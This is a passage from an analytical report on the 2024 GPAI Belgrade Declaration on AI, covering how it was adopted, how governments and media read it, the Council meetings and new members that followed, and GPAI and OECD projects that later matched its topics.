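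More members adopted the declaration than are recorded as attending the meeting. Tanjug wrote that all 45 countries attended, but the minutes list confirmed heads of delegation from only 36 countries and the EU, and five of those 36 took part online. The eight members missing from the list are Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, New Zealand and Spain. They may have sent junior officials who are not on the list, or consented in writing. The Serbian announcement covers all 44 countries, so these eight evidently agreed at some point, but the minutes do not record how.

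### Gaps in the record

The minutes do not show who suggested the UNESCO reference, whether the suggestion came from a member or an observer, who opposed it, or what their reasons were. The largest change from July is the absence of a list of risks. The minutes do not show whether the drafters started with July's list and removed it or wrote a new text without one.

Only the drafts could settle that, and they are not public. There is also no published account of how the UNESCO reference got into the July text. Belgrade is the only one of the four declarations with a summary record beside it on the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* page. The Commission's note of 18 November might describe an early version, but it carries the EU marking "LIMITE", which restricts its distribution.

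## How the declaration was read and what followed

### Readings of the text

Serbia, the host, made the largest claims for the declaration. Tanjug (2024) reported that science minister Jelena Begović called its adoption a major diplomatic success and said the declaration insisted on "mechanisms whereby AI will be regulated legally and ethically in the future". On the day the ministers met, the Serbian government had already described it as one "whose topic is the regulation of artificial intelligence".

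The text does not support that description. The word "regulation" does not appear in it, and "law" appears only in "the rule of law". The ministers created no mechanism and asked nobody else to create one. The closest they came was calling international cooperation and the involvement of all stakeholders "beneficial for effective governance". Begović's other claims are better supported. Getting 44 countries and the EU to agree on a text was a diplomatic achievement, and the declaration does deal with the gap between developed and developing countries.

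A year later Badža (2025), in *Deepening global recognition*, went further, describing the declaration as "pioneering" and as a source of principles for governing AI ethically and lawfully, and said Serbia had complied with those principles by establishing an AI strategy for 2025-2030. Badža writes as an insider, referring to Serbia's AI policy as "our commitment". The declaration contains no principles of its own, only a promise to build on the OECD's. Serbia had also adopted its first AI strategy in 2019, so it could well have written a new one without the declaration.

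Other members made more modest claims. Australia's Department of Industry presented the declaration as a sign of commitment to the OECD AI Principles and stressed the value of a credible international evidence base. Both points fit the text. But the department went too far when it added that members' support "will make sure the benefits of AI are shared across the globe", because the ministers had promised only to study AI divides and publicise GPAI's work. According to Galjuš, in *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*, Slovakia's ministry for digital affairs said that the declaration emphasised international cooperation and the ethical use of AI. The text refers to cooperation throughout, but it uses the word "ethical" only once, in a list of adjectives.

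State media outside the membership also covered the summit. China Daily said the declaration had "clear priorities", although the ministers listed their eight topics only as examples and did not rank them. Its report named employment, data governance, privacy, biotechnology and the environment, but not risk. The report mostly relayed Serbia's announcement, so it is poor evidence of what the Chinese government thought. In Vietnam, the Communist Party's newspaper, Nhan Dan, described Bletchley rather than Belgrade as the pioneering commitment on AI. It also reported that OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann had called for a global legal framework, which was not one of the four priorities in his opening speech.

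The ITU's 2025 governance report lists the declaration by name and date in an annex of multilateral initiatives, without comment. Scholars, think tanks and civil society groups appear to have published no analysis of it.

### The Bratislava plan and its outcome

The ministers had said they looked forward to contributing to the AI Action Summit in Paris. They did so on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened, at a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris hosted by France, Serbia and Slovakia. According to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, ministers from the 44 member countries attended, and France invited 20 other states. Romania, which was not a member, sent its digital minister, who described taking part as a step towards joining the OECD.

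The next meeting the ministers had promised, in Bratislava, seems not to have taken place, although Slovakia made detailed plans for it. Slovakia announced a GPAI summit for 25-26 November, with a ministerial Council meeting, in a note to other EU governments, the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Ministers were to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" that would welcome GPAI's recent work and set its direction for 2026.

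The planned programme was more specific about safety than the Belgrade text. It included a session on keeping AI safe and secure throughout its lifecycle, with presentations on GPAI's generative AI safety project and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Other sessions would have covered computing power, energy, investment, agriculture and jobs.

Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised a different event in Bratislava that week, the BratislavAI Forum, which ran from 24 to 26 November, according to Ščepánová (2025), in *BratislavAI Forum 2025*. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, says it included a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. Neither account mentions GPAI. Slovakia's foreign minister used the forum to meet the UN's technology envoy and back the UN's efforts to set common rules for AI,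 according to TASR's *Blanar Meets UN Tech Envoy Gill to Discuss Global AI Rules*.

No known public record shows the GPAI Council meeting in Bratislava or adopting anything there. The OECD's list of GPAI declarations ends with Belgrade, which is good evidence that no Bratislava Declaration exists. It is weaker evidence that the ministers never met, because the list omits meetings that produced no declaration. The high-level summit might have absorbed some of the planned GPAI programme.

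The reason for the change is also unclear. Under GPAI's concept note for the merger, members can adjust how often the Council meets, depending on the budget, and the chair is expected to pay for hosting it. Missing a year would therefore be within GPAI's rules, though it would break the ministers' promise in Belgrade.

### The New Delhi Council of February 2026

The next Council meeting on record took place in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than fourteen months after Belgrade. India hosted it alongside the AI Impact Summit, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley. An OECD member and a non-member, South Korea and Singapore, again co-chaired the Council.

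The meeting produced a summary statement by GPAI's co-chairs instead of a declaration. The co-chairs reported that ministers had praised the partnership for connecting research and AI policy, "guided by the 2024 GPAI Belgrade Declaration". This is the most direct evidence that the Belgrade Declaration had any effect, but it is weak. The co-chairs named no decision or project that the declaration had changed, and diplomats routinely cite the last agreed text.

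South Korea's science ministry said participants agreed on the importance of making AI systems more accountable, securing stable access to computing infrastructure and putting policies into practice, DigitalToday reported. Its minister, Bae Kyunghoon, wanted to move from discussing AI's potential to using it responsibly and achieving tangible results.

### Malta and Saudi Arabia

The Council also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, the first countries to join since the declaration. The Belgrade ministers had looked forward to new members "including developing and emerging economies", but neither country is poor.

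Malta, already an EU member, joined without controversy. Its economy minister cited a chance to shape AI's future and gain access to global expertise (Malta's Ministry for the Economy, *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). Saudi Arabia gave similar reasons, expecting to help shape international standards and attract investment (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance*, 2026).

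Saudi Arabia's membership is hard to reconcile with the declaration's opening clause, in which the ministers reaffirmed "our shared core values", including individual liberty and democracy. The country is an absolute monarchy without an elected national legislature. An objector could also cite the OECD AI Principles, one of which requires respect for human rights and democratic values. GPAI's conditions for joining also call for a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights".

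One argument for admitting Saudi Arabia is that the ministers asked the countries and organisations they wanted to work with for "a shared commitment to the OECD AI Principles", not for a democratic system of government. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported that the country had formally adhered to the OECD Recommendation by June 2025. The human rights principle is also addressed to those who build and run AI systems, so a government can endorse it without being a democracy. The ministers also wanted a broad range of "national and regional perspectives", to which Saudi Arabia, as the first Arab member, arguably adds.

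Saudi Arabia also points to its record of submitting policies to the OECD's AI policy observatory. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reports that the country has submitted more than 60, the third-highest number of any country. The submissions are evidence of activity, but not that the policies protect anyone's rights, because the OECD does not vet them for effectiveness.

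Saudi Arabia formally meets the test in the clause on new members, but its membership is hard to reconcile with the opening clause on democracy. GPAI admits members by consensus, so no existing member blocked its entry. In practice, the members treated formal adherence to the Principles as enough, so the democracy clause has little force as a condition of membership.

### Projects that match the declaration

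The co-chairs' statement listed six key projects for GPAI's future work. Most of them match a topic in the declaration, but most also have an earlier origin:

| Project | Closest topic in the declaration | Earlier origin |
|---|---|---|
| Data on AI policies, computing capacity and investment | AI divides in infrastructure | OECD policy observatory, 2020 |
| Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | Risk identification and mitigation | G7, 2023 |
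| Analysis of new developments, including AI agents that carry out tasks with some independence | Risk identification and mitigation, loosely | Unclear |
| Catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI | Risk identification and mitigation | OECD framework for comparing such tools, 2021 |
| AI Policy Toolkit | Global AI divides | Cormann's opening speech in Belgrade |
| AI in agriculture and other sectors | Sustainable agriculture | GPAI's declaration of December 2023 |

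The declaration's influence is better judged by biotechnology, disability and gender, which were new topics in Belgrade, than by subjects that GPAI or the OECD had already taken up. None of the three is among the six key projects listed fourteen months later. GPAI may be studying them on a smaller scale, but the declaration's most distinctive additions had not become priorities.

The AI Policy Toolkit is the project closest to the declaration's aims on development. The OECD released a first version under the GPAI name in early June 2026. It has a questionnaire that helps governments find gaps in their AI policies, and an AI-powered search for examples from other countries. A ministry might find that its country has a national strategy but no oversight body, and then look up how neighbouring countries set theirs up.

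The questionnaire covers six areas: governance, research and investment, energy and computing, data, adoption, and skills. OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* explains that the questionnaire is organised by these areas, rather than by the OECD AI Principles, partly to signal that it is not a compliance audit. It does not score or rank countries. This probably makes governments more willing to use it, but it also means that the toolkit can't show whether a country follows the Principles. For example, a government can record that it has an oversight body without showing that the body works.

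The toolkit is still a beta version. The designers interviewed 14 officials and development agency staff and held workshops in several regions, but did not formally test the toolkit end to end before release. They have not yet published the planned factsheets on how to carry out each policy, and they want more examples from lower-income countries.

The OECD toolkit's link to Belgrade is uncertain. Cormann proposed a toolkit at the summit, but the declaration does not mention one. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, wrote for the OECD (2026) that the work had started with the OECD's own ministerial meeting in 2025.

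**The Hiroshima reporting framework** deals more directly with safety. Organisations use it to report publicly how they manage AI risks, measured against the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The OECD launched it in February 2025 at the G7's request. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The total was still 25 in May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the civil society group CAIDP.

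The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms. It has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or use them, and it covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations have pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and a preparatory school. It is due to use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. The wider reach should spread good habits, but more reports will provide little information about the riskiest systems if most come from small users of AI.

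The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* of November 2026 is far more concrete about safety than the Belgrade text. The Belgrade ministers promised only to "support and promote" safe AI, and the OECD AI Principles do not specify who must be able to shut down a misbehaving system. In the Paris call, developers of frontier models took on that duty, committing to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose known risks, and governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers. The call remained open after the first six governments signed, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, seven of them GPAI members. The signatories credited the Hiroshima process and the Seoul summit with laying the groundwork,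 but did not mention GPAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks means of enforcement.

### The declaration's influence on later work

Almost everyone who praised the declaration had helped to write it or was repeating someone who had. Serbia had a summit to promote, Australia and Slovakia had agreed to the text, and GPAI's co-chairs were describing their own organisation's record. Their praise is good evidence of what governments wanted the declaration to stand for, but it doesn't show whether the declaration mattered.

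The later projects do not show whether the declaration influenced GPAI's work. According to GPAI's minutes, the secretariat outlined its proposed projects for 2025 at the Belgrade meeting before the ministers turned to the declaration. The planners may have followed the draft text, or the drafters may have listed work that was already planned. Most of the projects that match the declaration could have gone ahead without it.
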